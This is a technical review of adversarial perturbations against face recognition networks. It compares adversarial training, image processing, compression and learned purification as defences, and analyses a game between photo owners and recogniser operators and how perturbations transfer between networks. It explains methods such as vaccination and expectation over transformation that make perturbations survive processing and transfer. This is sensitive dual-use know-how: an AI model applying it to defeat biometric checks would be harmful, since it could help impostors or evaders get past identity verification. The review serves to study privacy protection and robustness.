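The estimate for the training loss also has a problem. Two of the five IResNet50 networks used LMCL and AM-Softmax, which have the same formula, as Yang and colleagues note in their appendix. Yet these two networks had the highest and lowest values for dodging under BI, at 1.78 and 1.41. Something else must have differed, such as the margin, the scale or the course of training. Without several training runs per loss, it is hard to tell how much of any difference in this comparison comes from the loss.

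Yang and colleagues also recommend larger networks. The two largest LMCL networks, with over 40 million parameters each, were the hardest to dodge. Among smaller networks, however, robustness did not consistently increase with size. MobileFace, the smallest of the five lightweight networks at 1.2 million parameters, was the most robust of the five. It was also harder to dodge than FaceNet and SphereFace, which have about 28 million each.

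They found that networks trained with very accurate margin losses, such as ArcFace and CosFace, are not substantially more robust. The IResNet50 network trained with plain softmax reached 99.6% accuracy and a median dodging perturbation of 1.66 under BI, compared with 99.7% and 1.72 for the one trained with ArcFace's loss. The plain softmax version was the most robust of the five IResNet50 networks against impersonation. Across all 15 networks, though, accuracy correlates with resistance to dodging (about 0.7) and, more weakly, with resistance to impersonation (0.3). A more accurate network will probably be slightly harder to dodge, but the difference is less than one level per pixel value.

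### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer on perturbed images by including them in its training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes it as the most effective known way to make a network robust. It solves

minimise over w the average of [ maximum of L(f(x + t), y) over ‖t‖∞ ≤ ε ],

where w stands for the network's weights and the average runs over the training photographs. In practice, the training alternates between the two parts:

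1. Take a batch of training photographs with their correct identities.
2. Run PGD against the current network to find a harmful perturbation for each photograph.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations because the network has changed.

Yang and colleagues used nine steps of one level within an L∞ budget of 8. Each weight update therefore required nine extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation. They also tested TRADES, a variant that keeps the ordinary loss on the unperturbed photograph and adds a penalty if the perturbed version gets a different answer.

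The next table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reuses the adversarially trained CosFace and ArcFace networks and gives their architecture as IResNet50, so the ordinary versions shown here are also IResNet50. Accuracy is in per cent on unperturbed pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The last two columns give median dodging perturbations in levels.

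| Network | Accuracy | BI, L∞ | CW, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, ordinary | 99.7 | 1.78 | 0.85 |
| CosFace, adversarial training | 86.2 | 9.83 | 1.96 |
| ArcFace, ordinary | 99.7 | 1.72 | 0.81 |
| ArcFace, adversarial training | 87.7 | 9.89 | 1.86 |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 91.3 | 10.34 | 2.06 |
| TRADES | 91.0 | 10.59 | 2.38 |

Adversarial training multiplied the L∞ budget needed for dodging by more than five, far more than any choice of architecture or loss did. Random resizing and padding, the best defence that only processes the image, reached 4.56. But the CosFace network's error rate rose from 0.3% to 13.8%, which is too high for border control or payments.

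The protection is also weaker against kinds of perturbation not used in training. The L2 medians rose by a factor of only about 2.3, because the training perturbations had an L∞ limit. The 2017 budget of 1000 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.6 levels, and every adversarially trained network in the study has a median below that. A CW attack with a change of that size would therefore succeed on more than half of the pairs, even against these networks.

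The defended networks' true resistance may be even lower, because a weak attack can make a defended network look more robust than it is. Yang and colleagues used 20 steps for BI, whereas today's standard test, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), is the stronger AutoAttack. The difference hardly matters for ordinary networks.

### Face recognisers in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent test of a range of face networks, *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), uses a different kind of attack. It edits faces through an image generator, making a person look slightly older or turn their head, and uses the recogniser's gradients to choose the edits that most reduce the match. The test covered seven networks, including a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches instead of using convolutions. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that each network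 still matched under the strongest edits. Without edits, all seven matched at least 97% of these pairs in both collections.

| Network | Labeled Faces in the Wild | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | 52.6 | 45.5 |
| MagFace | 52.2 | 40.8 |
| MobileFace | 50.2 | 38.5 |
| ArcFace | 45.0 | 34.4 |
| LightCNN | 40.5 | 34.0 |
| RepVGG | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| ResNet | 39.5 | 34.6 |

The MagFace, MobileFace and ArcFace networks share an architecture but were trained differently. Their rates differ by about 7 percentage points on the first collection, compared with 13 points between architectures, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding for dodging. The lightweight MobileFace beat a 152-layer ResNet, so size did not help here. The samples are small (216 and 156 pairs), so each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the transformer's lead over MobileFace could be chance. At this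 strength, people also found it much harder to recognise the edited face as the same person.

Studies of ordinary image classifiers have disagreed since 2021 about whether transformers resist pixel perturbations better than convolutional networks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found no extra security, with accuracy at 0% under the CW attack and Auto-PGD and below 6% under PGD and MI-FGSM. Shao and Shi (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. The two results may be compatible, since a test that reduces every network's accuracy to zero cannot show a difference that would appear at a smaller perturbation budget. Using a transformer for face recognition is at best a modest obstacle to an attacker who has its gradients.

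Adversarial training still reduces accuracy, though by varying amounts. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports this for classifiers that name people from a fixed list, as in the 2017 study. Training with ten-step PGD and a budget of about 8 levels reduced accuracy from 96.9% to 93.3% on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and from 91.2% to 83.4% on CelebA, another such collection. The ordinary CelebA network started from the FaceScrub network's weights, which may explain part of the drop on CelebA. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared defended general image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture and still found a substantial loss of accuracy.

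Shapira and colleagues report an exception. They continued training pretrained ResNet and RepVGG networks on a mixture of unperturbed faces, edited faces, and edited faces with added PGD perturbations. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, ResNet's match rate under the strongest edits rose from 39.5% to 50.7%, and its rate on unedited pairs rose from 99.1% to 99.5%, a difference of one pair. The gain under edits is much smaller than the fivefold increase in Yang and colleagues' networks. It suggests that networks can gain some robustness without a visible loss of accuracy, but it concerns edits to a face's appearance, so a developer worried about pixel perturbations would still need to test the hardened network with BI or Auto-PGD.

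## Testing after the image is saved and processed

In a white-box test, the network receives the perturbed pixel values directly, at its own input size and without rounding. A posted photograph instead reaches a recogniser as a file, which the operator can blur, crop or clean before classifying it.

### The six treatments of 2017

Oh and colleagues start with basic processing, the resizing and rounding that nobody can avoid when saving a perturbed image as an ordinary file. The other five treatments start from that file:

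- Translation shifts the image by a random offset of up to 10% of its width and height.
- Noise adds an independent random number to every value, with a standard deviation of 10 levels.
- Blur applies a Gaussian kernel with a random width of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. A width of 1 changes nothing.
- Cropping cuts the image at a random offset of up to 10% of its sides and enlarges the rest to the original size.
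- The combination averages the recogniser's scores over copies treated in each of these four ways and the untreated file.

For translation, noise, blur and cropping, the recogniser averages its scores over five random copies of the image. Oh and colleagues took these four treatments from Graese, Rozsa and Boult, who had tried them on perturbed handwritten digits. The treatments raised recognition of those digits from 0% to between 58% (noise) and 76% (cropping), without any retraining of the network.

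### Results on GoogLeNet

The table gives GoogLeNet's recognition rates in per cent after each treatment, with the usual L2 limit of 1000. Before any treatment, all four methods had reduced the rate to zero.

| Treatment | No perturbation | BI | GA | DeepFool | GAMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87.8 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 51.8 | 4.0 |
| Translation | 87.6 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 75.6 | 6.6 |
| Noise | 64.0 | 16.8 | 14.1 | 56.5 | 15.0 |
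| Blur | 81.2 | 28.6 | 28.4 | 72.5 | 22.2 |
| Cropping | 85.4 | 27.4 | 23.7 | 76.9 | 16.7 |
| Combination | 87.3 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 75.5 | 9.9 |

Basic processing alone restores recognition to 51.8% for DeepFool, but to no more than 8.6% for the other three methods. Rounding helps explain the gap, because its root-mean-square error of about 0.29 levels is roughly the size of the changes DeepFool makes. The published rates combine the effects of rounding and resizing, but a tester can isolate rounding by also saving the image at the network's input size, so that it needs no resizing.

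The remaining treatments almost cancel DeepFool's effect. In all five cases, recognition of its photographs recovers to between 86% and 90% of the rate for unperturbed photographs given the same treatment. Noise seems to undo less of the effect than the others, but it also reduces recognition of unperturbed photographs to 64.0%.

Blur is the most effective treatment against GAMAN, raising its recognition rate to 22.2%, which is still lower than the rates for BI and GA under blur. GAMAN also has the lowest rate under every other treatment except noise, where GA's rate is 14.1% and GAMAN's is 15.0%. That difference is about 43 of the 4,820 photographs and could be chance.

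The combination restores much less recognition than blur alone, at 9.9% for GAMAN. One likely reason is that the average includes the untreated file, where a wrong identity can score far enough ahead to outweigh the results from the other copies. An operator trying to undo perturbations may therefore do better with one strong treatment than with a combination.

### The other three networks

Oh and colleagues repeated the test on AlexNet, VGG and ResNet-152. GAMAN gave the lowest rate of the four methods under all six treatments on each of them, so noise on GoogLeNet is the only exception in 24 comparisons. These are GAMAN's rates:

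| Network | Basic | Translation | Noise | Blur | Cropping | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.4 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| VGG | 1.6 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 31.8 | 18.4 |

ResNet-152's recognition rate recovers far more than those of the other networks. Cropping raises it to 31.8% for images perturbed with GAMAN, 43.7% for GA, 45.3% for BI and 84.2% for DeepFool, compared with 89.3% for unperturbed photographs cropped in the same way. Translation barely changes the rate on VGG but more than triples it on ResNet-152. Oh and colleagues do not explain this difference between networks. A perturbation's durability on one network is therefore a poor predictor of its durability on another, even when the tester has the gradients of both.

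The paper calls cropping the strongest treatment for AlexNet and ResNet-152, and blur the strongest for VGG and GoogLeNet. On AlexNet, however, cropping is strongest only against BI and, by a tenth of a point, GA. Blur is slightly stronger than cropping against GAMAN, and translation is strongest against DeepFool.

Neither BI nor GA consistently gives the lower rate after basic processing. On AlexNet the rate is 4.8% with GA and 10.0% with BI, but on ResNet-152 it is 15.2% with GA and 10.9% with BI. Before processing, both methods had reduced the ResNet-152 rate to zero.

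### Vaccination

A user who expects a treatment can compute the perturbation through it. If n is the treatment, the method climbs L(f(n(x + t)), y) instead of L(f(x + t), y), which Oh and colleagues call vaccination. When the treatment is random, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw five random versions of the treatment, for example five blur widths.
2. Apply each version to the current image x + t.
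3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each of the five results, back through the treatment to t.
4. Average the five gradients and take the usual step.

The combination averages one gradient from each of the four treatments and one from the untreated image, so every vaccinated version requires five gradient computations per step. The treatment has to be differentiable. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a tester who wants to include it has to substitute a smooth approximation.

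Expectation over transformation (EOT) rests on the same idea. It seeks the perturbation that solves

maximise E[L(f(n(x + t)), y)] over t, subject to ‖t‖ ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the random treatments n. The five gradients in vaccination are a sample from that average. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* describes EOT as the standard remedy when image processing weakens a perturbation.

Taking the gradient through a blur helps the perturbation survive it. Suppose a blur gives each pixel in a row half of its own value and a quarter of each neighbour's. A perturbation that alternates between +2 and −2 vanishes. If the signs change only every second pixel, half of it survives, and with longer runs nearly all of it does. The gradient is also blurred on its way back, so its alternating part drops out and the method uses its perturbation budget on coarser patterns that survive.

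The next table gives GoogLeNet's recognition rates for GAMAN and its vaccinated versions. The rows are the user's choices and the columns the operator's.

| Vaccinated against | Basic | Translation | Noise | Blur | Cropping | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 6.6 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 |
| Translation | 2.5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 18.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Noise | 5.8 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
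| Blur | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Cropping | 2.6 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Combination | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Blur vaccination cuts the rate under blur from 22.2% to 5.8%. It also gives the lowest rate under every other treatment except noise, and is better than cropping vaccination even under cropping. Oh and colleagues suggest that noise is the exception because it adds fine-grained patterns, whereas the other treatments smooth the image. The results for noise vaccination fit this explanation, since it helps a great deal against noise but makes the perturbation weaker under basic processing, translation and blur. Because every vaccinated version used the same number of gradients, these results also show that the extra gradients alone do not account for the gains.

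On ResNet-152, blur vaccination reduces the recognition rate under cropping from 31.8% to 5.3%, and cropping vaccination reduces it to 3.2%. A high recognition rate after processing therefore comes partly from computing the perturbation without accounting for processing.

### The game between the user and the operator

Oh and colleagues model the operator and the user as players in a two-person game, in which neither knows what the other will choose. The operator's payoff is the recognition rate and the user's is the misrecognition rate. The two rates always add up to 100%, so each player gains exactly what the other loses.

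Suppose first that the user and the operator must each make one fixed choice. The user chooses the row with the smallest maximum. The row maxima, from top to bottom, are 22.2%, 18.5%, 23.6%, 8.6%, 18.1% and 9.5%, so the user chooses blur vaccination, which guarantees a rate of at most 8.6%. The operator chooses the column with the largest minimum, which is blur and guarantees a rate of at least 5.8%.

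Between 5.8% and 8.6%, the outcome depends on which side correctly guesses the other's choice. If the user always vaccinates against blur, the operator does better by adding noise. If the operator always adds noise, the user does better by vaccinating against noise, and the operator then does better by going back to blur. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game of this kind, both sides can close such a gap by choosing at random with the right probabilities.

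For the user, the right mixture turns out to involve only blur and combined vaccination. Let p be the share of photographs with blur vaccination. The expected recognition rate is 8.6p + 5.2(1 − p) if the operator adds noise and 5.8p + 9.5(1 − p) if the operator blurs. The two are equal when 7.1p = 4.3, which gives p = 0.61. With 61% blur vaccination and 39% combined vaccination, the rates are

noise: 0.61 · 8.6 + 0.39 · 5.2 = 7.27

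blur: 0.61 · 5.8 + 0.39 · 9.5 = 7.24.

Cropping gives 3.1%, and the other three treatments all stay below 2%. The bound of 7.3% that Oh and colleagues report is therefore correct.

The user cannot improve on this mixture by using the other rows, because an operator who adds noise to 52% of the photographs and blurs the other 48% gets 7.3% against either vaccination in the mixture and at least 13.7% against the other four choices.

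If the user knows that the operator plays badly, the rate can drop further, to 5.8% against an operator who always blurs and 3.4% against one who picks among the six treatments with equal probability. In both cases, the user's best strategy is to vaccinate every photograph against blur instead of mixing.

Oh and colleagues also solve the game for the other networks:

| Network | Blur vaccination | Combined vaccination | Bound on recognition rate |
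|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | – | 6.4% |
| VGG | 86% | 14% | 4.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 39% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 31% | 69% | 8.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from vaccination. On GoogLeNet, it lowers the worst case from 22.2% to 8.6%, and randomising lowers it by another 1.3 points.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The 7.3% bound holds for any mixture of the six treatments in the table, but not necessarily for a seventh. Oh and colleagues give a small example in which the user doesn't know about the noise treatment. The user vaccinates every photograph against blur and expects at most 5.8%, but the operator adds noise and gets 8.6%.

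A new treatment could do much more damage than that. Adding a column to the table cannot lower the bound, because the operator can ignore the new option. If some treatment brought recognition back to 50% in every row, no mixture of the existing vaccinations could get the bound below 50%.

Oh and colleagues reply that the framework "cannot do much about the unknown strategies" but that both sides can extend their lists as technology develops. This is a reasonable answer for future uploads, but it does not help with photographs already online, because the operator can keep the file and process it years later with tools that did not exist when the user chose a perturbation.

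The bound also assumes a fixed network known to both sides. An operator with enough computing power could retrain the network on perturbed photographs. Oh and colleagues suggest adding the network's parameters to the operator's choices, but this makes the set of choices infinite and the payoffs non-convex. They call such games an open question.

The mixture works only if the operator cannot tell which vaccination the user applied to a photograph. If the operator could tell, its best responses would be noise against blur vaccination and blur against combined vaccination. The rate would then be 0.61 · 8.6 + 0.39 · 9.5, or about 9.0%, which is worse for the user than the fixed choice. The bound is also an average per photograph, so someone who posts 20 photographs should expect one or two of them to give a correct match. An operator who knows that the 20 show the same person could also pool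 the scores, an option the 2017 game does not include.

The game overstates the operator's success in one respect, because it counts only perturbed photographs. On ordinary photographs, adding noise lowers GoogLeNet's accuracy by 23.8 points and blurring lowers it by 6.6. Against the optimal mixture, blurring every photograph increases the total number of correct names only if at least half of all photographs are perturbed, and adding noise does so only if more than three-quarters are. The operator of a general search engine would probably use neither, but someone looking for a particular person known to perturb photographs would accept the lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

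### Compression

The 2017 treatments include no lossy compression, although many websites recompress uploads. JPEG, the most common format, divides an image into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds finer patterns more coarsely, so, like blur, it removes fine perturbations more readily than coarse ones.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* measures the effect on 300 face photographs and recognisers that had not supplied the gradients. Lower quality settings mean stronger compression. The rates show how often the compressed photograph no longer matched the person's unperturbed one, in per cent:

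| Perturbation | Quality 100 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.9 | 35.5 | 28.7 |
| Budget-allocating attack | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.0 |

MI-FGSM's success rate falls by nearly half between the highest and lowest settings. Unperturbed photographs matched every time, so compression alone never caused a failed match.

The second attack, from earlier work by the same researchers, predicts how much each pixel may change instead of setting the same limit everywhere. It puts 97% of its squared perturbation energy in the part of the image that a face recogniser would crop, compared with 62% for MI-FGSM. The researchers conclude that compression has almost no effect on a well-placed perturbation. However, the attack's largest changes are about 26 levels, compared with 16 for MI-FGSM, so part of its advantage may come from making larger changes. The rate can also stay above 90%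 while the underlying distance falls.

Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compressed face crops much more harshly, to 1,024 or 512 bytes, as a barcode on an identity document might require. One of their attacks, which uses no gradients, replaces a crop's fine detail with crafted noise, so the perturbation lies where a codec discards most. The table shows how much the attack reduced cosine similarity, averaged over four recognisers, and how much of that reduction remained after JPEG compression.

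| L∞ budget, in levels | Uncompressed | 1,024 bytes | 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 15.3 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 25.5 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

At 1,024 bytes, between 57% and 80% of the loss in similarity remains. At 512 bytes most of it disappears, but the recogniser also loses most of its usefulness. In tests on unperturbed crops 112 pixels wide, ArcFace's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common) rose from 0.25% at 1,024 bytes to 33.4% at 512. Codecs that removed more of the perturbation also tended to preserve identity less well. The loss figures measure changes in similarity, not success rates, but the results suggest that an operator cannot simply compress harder until the perturbation is gone.

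Filtering and resizing have had little effect on some recent protective masks. *Protego* (2025) reports face-search tests after Gaussian filtering, median filtering, JPEG compression and resizing. Recall, the share of a person's photographs that the search finds, stayed between 49% and 63% for an earlier mask called Chameleon and between 33% and 45% for another called OPOM. Recall stayed nearly constant for Protego's own mask, which the software bends to fit the pose of each face. Some of the treatments strengthened the protection.

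### Learned purification

An operator can also train a network to undo perturbations. *FaceGuard* (2020) describes a purifier that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it,

cleaned image = perturbed image − estimated perturbation,

with training that keeps the estimate small and rewards a match with the original face. Such a purifier depends on the perturbations it has seen. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, therefore trained theirs on perturbations from several networks, chosen to differ as much as possible. Against transferred attacks on a ResNet-34, they report average defence rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 but only above 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures. Neither collection is a test of face recognition.

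Diffusion purification needs no examples of perturbed images. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. The purifier first mixes the photograph with random noise,

noisy image = √a · photograph + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and then lets the model remove the noise. As a gets smaller, the noise swamps the perturbation and the model rebuilds the picture from what it has learned about clean images. It also has to invent more of the face, so an operator who adds too much noise loses the identity along with the perturbation.

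Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, tested three purifiers on Labeled Faces in the Wild: DiffPure, a diffusion purifier; CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs; and BINN, an invertible network that learns from pairs of protected and original photographs. The table gives the protection rate after purification, which is 100% minus the recogniser's accuracy.

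| Protection | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1 | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| Chameleon | 70.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| ARFP | 93.4 | 86.5 | 91.2 |

Fawkes moves a photograph's embedding towards that of another person. *Fawkes* (2020) reports protection above 95%, but mainly against recognisers trained on the altered photographs, so the drop from 95% to 23% does not measure the effect of purification. Zhang and colleagues give no rates before purification for Fawkes or Chameleon in this comparison, but they report that after purification with BINN the recogniser correctly identified about 90% of the faces protected by Fawkes and 78% of those protected by Chameleon.

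ARFP is their own method. A generator network produces the perturbation from the photograph and a secret key, and trains against a second network that tries to restore the original. The two take turns improving. This resembles vaccination, with a purifier that adapts in place of a fixed blur. Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes:

| Version | Before BINN | After BINN |
|---|---|---|
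| Full ARFP | 95.9 | 91.2 |
| Without the restoring network | 93.8 | 24.5 |
| Without the key | 94.1 | 41.2 |

Without the restoring network, protection is excellent before the photographs are processed but falls to 24.5% afterwards. Testing only before processing would therefore make the versions with and without the network look almost equal.

However, the 91.2% has the same weakness as the 2017 bound. ARFP was trained against a restoring network and tested against only three purifiers, and the attacker in these tests had neither the key nor the protector's internal parameters. Anyone who can run the protection software can make unlimited pairs of original and protected photographs, though with other keys. A larger purifier trained on such pairs would be a harder test.

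Purification is also a problem when a diffusion model generates the protected photograph, because the model smooths away the changes meant to mislead the recogniser. In *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025) counter this by first tuning an extra input at each denoising step so that the model reproduces the photograph's fine detail. They then alter the model's internal code for the image. Impersonation succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 51.1% for DiffProtect, an earlier diffusion method. Both figures are averages over two collections of faces and four recognisers that had not supplied the gradients. The paper measured these rates on the images as generated, so they do not show how well the protection would survive if an operator ran a separate purifier.

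General-purpose restoration seems to weaken protection much less than a purifier trained on the protection itself. *AEGIS* (2025), which perturbs three-dimensional face avatars, reports that the avatars still never matched after median filtering, bilateral filtering, a reduction in colour depth, or processing with GFPGAN, which repairs damaged faces, or Real-ESRGAN, which sharpens images. The perturbations had a budget of 0.2, which would be 51 levels if it refers to colours scaled from 0 to 1, so they could be much larger than those of 2017.

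## Testing on recognisers the perturbation was not made for

The owner of a photograph rarely has the gradients of the recogniser that will process it, so a perturbation computed on one network has to work on another. The 2017 paper and its supplement don't directly test this for any of the six methods. Oh and colleagues had four networks that recognised the same 366 people and could have tested photographs perturbed for one network on the other three, but they report no recognition rates for this. Their closest experiment uses perturbations that disrupt some networks and help others.

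### Selective perturbations

Suppose a user wants a cloud service to keep sorting photographs by person while another recogniser fails. Oh and colleagues compute a loss for each network and maximise

Σ λ(k)·L(k) − Σ λ(j)·L(j),

where k runs over the networks to disrupt, j runs over the networks to help, and the weights λ are positive. They set every weight to 1 and used GAMAN. The table gives recognition rates in per cent after basic processing, averaged where a group has two networks.

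| Disrupted | Helped | L2 budget | Disrupted: unperturbed | Disrupted: perturbed | Helped: unperturbed | Helped: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | none | 1000 | 87.8 | 4.0 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 1000 | 87.8 | 8.7 | 83.8 | 97.9 |
| AlexNet, ResNet-152 | VGG, GoogLeNet | 1000 | 87.4 | 17.7 | 87.0 | 97.7 |
| AlexNet, ResNet-152 | VGG, GoogLeNet | 2000 | 87.4 | 3.8 | 87.0 | 97.8 |

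AlexNet misidentified about 780 of the 4,820 unperturbed photographs but only about 100 of those perturbed in its favour. Improving AlexNet's accuracy raised GoogLeNet's recognition rate from 4.0% to 8.7%, a small drawback for the user.

The loss of effectiveness was greater with two networks in each group. With a separate GAMAN perturbation for each network, AlexNet and ResNet-152 averaged 4.4% after basic processing, compared with 17.7% with the shared perturbation. Part of the increase comes from helping VGG and GoogLeNet, and part from using one perturbation against two networks. Doubling the budget offset both effects.

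These results show that two networks trained to recognise the same people can respond to a perturbation in opposite ways, so success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other. But they don't show that ordinary perturbations fail to transfer, because an ordinary perturbation isn't optimised to help the second network.

Ordinary perturbations can transfer between two networks even when a selective perturbation can raise one network's loss and lower the other's. Suppose the two loss gradients have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is c. A small perturbation along the first gradient raises the second loss c times as fast as the first. A small perturbation along the first gradient minus the second raises the first loss and lowers the second, each at √((1 − c)/2) times the fastest possible rate. With c = 0.5, for example, both factors are 0.5.

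### What transfer requires

A second toy recogniser makes this concrete. It gives the unperturbed photograph the same scores as the first, but C responds differently to the pixels:

A = 6 − t1

B = 2

C = 1 + 4·t1

The gradient of C − A is (3, 4) in the first recogniser and (5, 0) in the second. Both gradients have length 5, so the boundary with C is at a distance of 1 in both recognisers. The cosine between the gradients is 0.6. The table uses perturbations computed from the first recogniser, plus a selective one that disrupts the first and helps the second.

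| Perturbation | L2 norm | C − A, first recogniser | C − A, second recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, (0.61, 0.82) | 1.02 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| DeepFool stretched, (1.2, 1.6) | 2.00 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| GAMAN, (1.50, 1.33) | 2.00 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Selective, (−0.4, 1.8) | 1.84 | 1.0 | −7.0 |

DeepFool's perturbation transfers to the second recogniser only after it is scaled up. GAMAN's perturbation transfers without scaling, and by a wider margin than the scaled-up DeepFool perturbation, but only because its early detour towards B happens to work against the second recogniser too.

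If the scores are linear and the second network's boundary lies at distance d, then to cross it a perturbation needs a norm of d divided by the cosine between its direction and that network's gradient. With a cosine of 0.6, that is 1.67 times d. If both networks' boundaries were equally far away, DeepFool's overshoot of 2% would be enough only with a cosine of at least 0.98. DeepFool's perturbations should therefore transfer badly unless a tester enlarges them.

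This is still a prediction for faces. The transfer tests by Zhong and Deng, by Yang and colleagues and in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* include neither DeepFool nor GAMAN. Anyone who replicates the 2017 study could test the prediction with little extra work by running the photographs perturbed by each method through the other three networks. The results would probably overstate how well all six methods transfer, because the four networks learned the 366 identities from the same photographs.

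### Label losses and embedding losses

Zhong and Deng tested transfer between four face networks with the same architecture, a modified ResNet-50, and the same softmax training loss. Each was trained on a different public face dataset: CASIA-WebFace, IMDb-Face, VGGFace2 or MS-Celeb-1M.

The impersonation tests paired each of 100 source photographs with each of 100 target photographs of other people, giving 10,000 pairs. Each source photograph was perturbed to match its target, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 levels. An attempt counted as a success if the other network's distance between the two photographs fell below a threshold at which it accepts one impostor in a thousand.

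The label attacks aim at the training identity that the surrogate predicts for the target photograph, and the embedding attacks aim at the photograph's embedding. Each has a one-step version, which corresponds to FGS, and a version with 13 signed steps of one level each, which corresponds to BI. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Surrogate → target network | Label, one step | Label, 13 steps | Embedding, one step | Embedding, 13 steps |
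|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace → IMDb-Face | 1.85 | 2.00 | 9.44 | 11.10 |
| WebFace → VGGFace2 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 7.47 | 7.29 |
| WebFace → MS-Celeb-1M | 1.37 | 1.17 | 6.11 | 4.95 |
| IMDb-Face → WebFace | 2.84 | 4.03 | 15.76 | 30.90 |
| IMDb-Face → VGGFace2 | 1.87 | 2.34 | 9.99 | 15.67 |
| IMDb-Face → MS-Celeb-1M | 2.42 | 2.27 | 11.50 | 12.71 |
| VGGFace2 → WebFace | 13.16 | 31.92 | 23.60 | 65.95 |
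| VGGFace2 → IMDb-Face | 12.80 | 28.00 | 19.11 | 53.90 |
| VGGFace2 → MS-Celeb-1M | 10.74 | 16.01 | 15.18 | 32.24 |
| MS-Celeb-1M → WebFace | 5.80 | 15.20 | 14.05 | 36.43 |
| MS-Celeb-1M → IMDb-Face | 6.87 | 18.34 | 14.71 | 37.57 |
| MS-Celeb-1M → VGGFace2 | 4.94 | 11.65 | 10.54 | 25.19 |

With 13 steps, the embedding loss did better than the label loss in all twelve rows, by a factor of 1.9 to 7.7. The average success rate was 27.8% with the embedding loss and 11.2% with the label loss.

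Zhong and Deng suggest two reasons: the predicted labels are only stand-ins, and different networks' embedding spaces are more alike than their lists of identities.

The results for the surrogate trained on VGGFace2 support the explanation about labels. The target photographs also came from VGGFace2, so this network may have seen those people in training and predicted their true identities. It is by far the best surrogate for the label attacks. With it, the embedding loss has only about a twofold advantage, compared with 4.2 to 7.7 times with the surrogates trained on WebFace and IMDb-Face. Because the target photographs came from the same collection, it is risky to conclude that VGGFace2 is the best training collection for a surrogate.

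A label attack can also be weak against the network it was made for. In the re-identification study, attacking a ResNet-50 through its training labels lowered that same network's retrieval score (explained below) only from 77.5 to 52.9, whereas attacking the distance lowered it to 0.4. Part of the advantage of embedding losses therefore comes from optimising the quantity that the recogniser uses.

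Thirteen-step attacks succeeded more often than one-step attacks in 20 of the 24 comparisons in the table. The four exceptions have some of the lowest success rates. The printed formula for the one-step embedding attack lacks the factor ε. Read literally, it would change each pixel value by one level instead of ten, making the comparison unfair. However, Zhong and Deng say the attacks have the same limit.

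### How plain iteration overfits its surrogate

Zhong and Deng tracked the average distance between the embeddings of 100 pairs over the iterations, on the surrogate and on three other networks. With plain iteration, the distance on the surrogate kept falling, but the distances on the other networks remained much larger. Raising the number of iterations from 13 to 1,500 hardly changed the success rate on other networks, with or without momentum, because the extra steps improved the perturbation only for the surrogate.

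Repeatedly adjusting a perturbation against one surrogate resembles overfitting, where a model learns details of its training examples that do not occur elsewhere. The surrogate's gradient can be thought of as the sum of two patterns, one that other networks also respond to and one peculiar to the surrogate. Repeated gradient steps exploit both, and an attacker cannot tell them apart from the surrogate's loss alone.

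The remedies all vary something during the run, so that peculiar patterns tend to cancel out:

- Momentum dilutes any pattern that appears at only one point along the path.
- Varied inputs shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each gradient computation. A fine pattern that works only at exact pixel positions loses its advantage.
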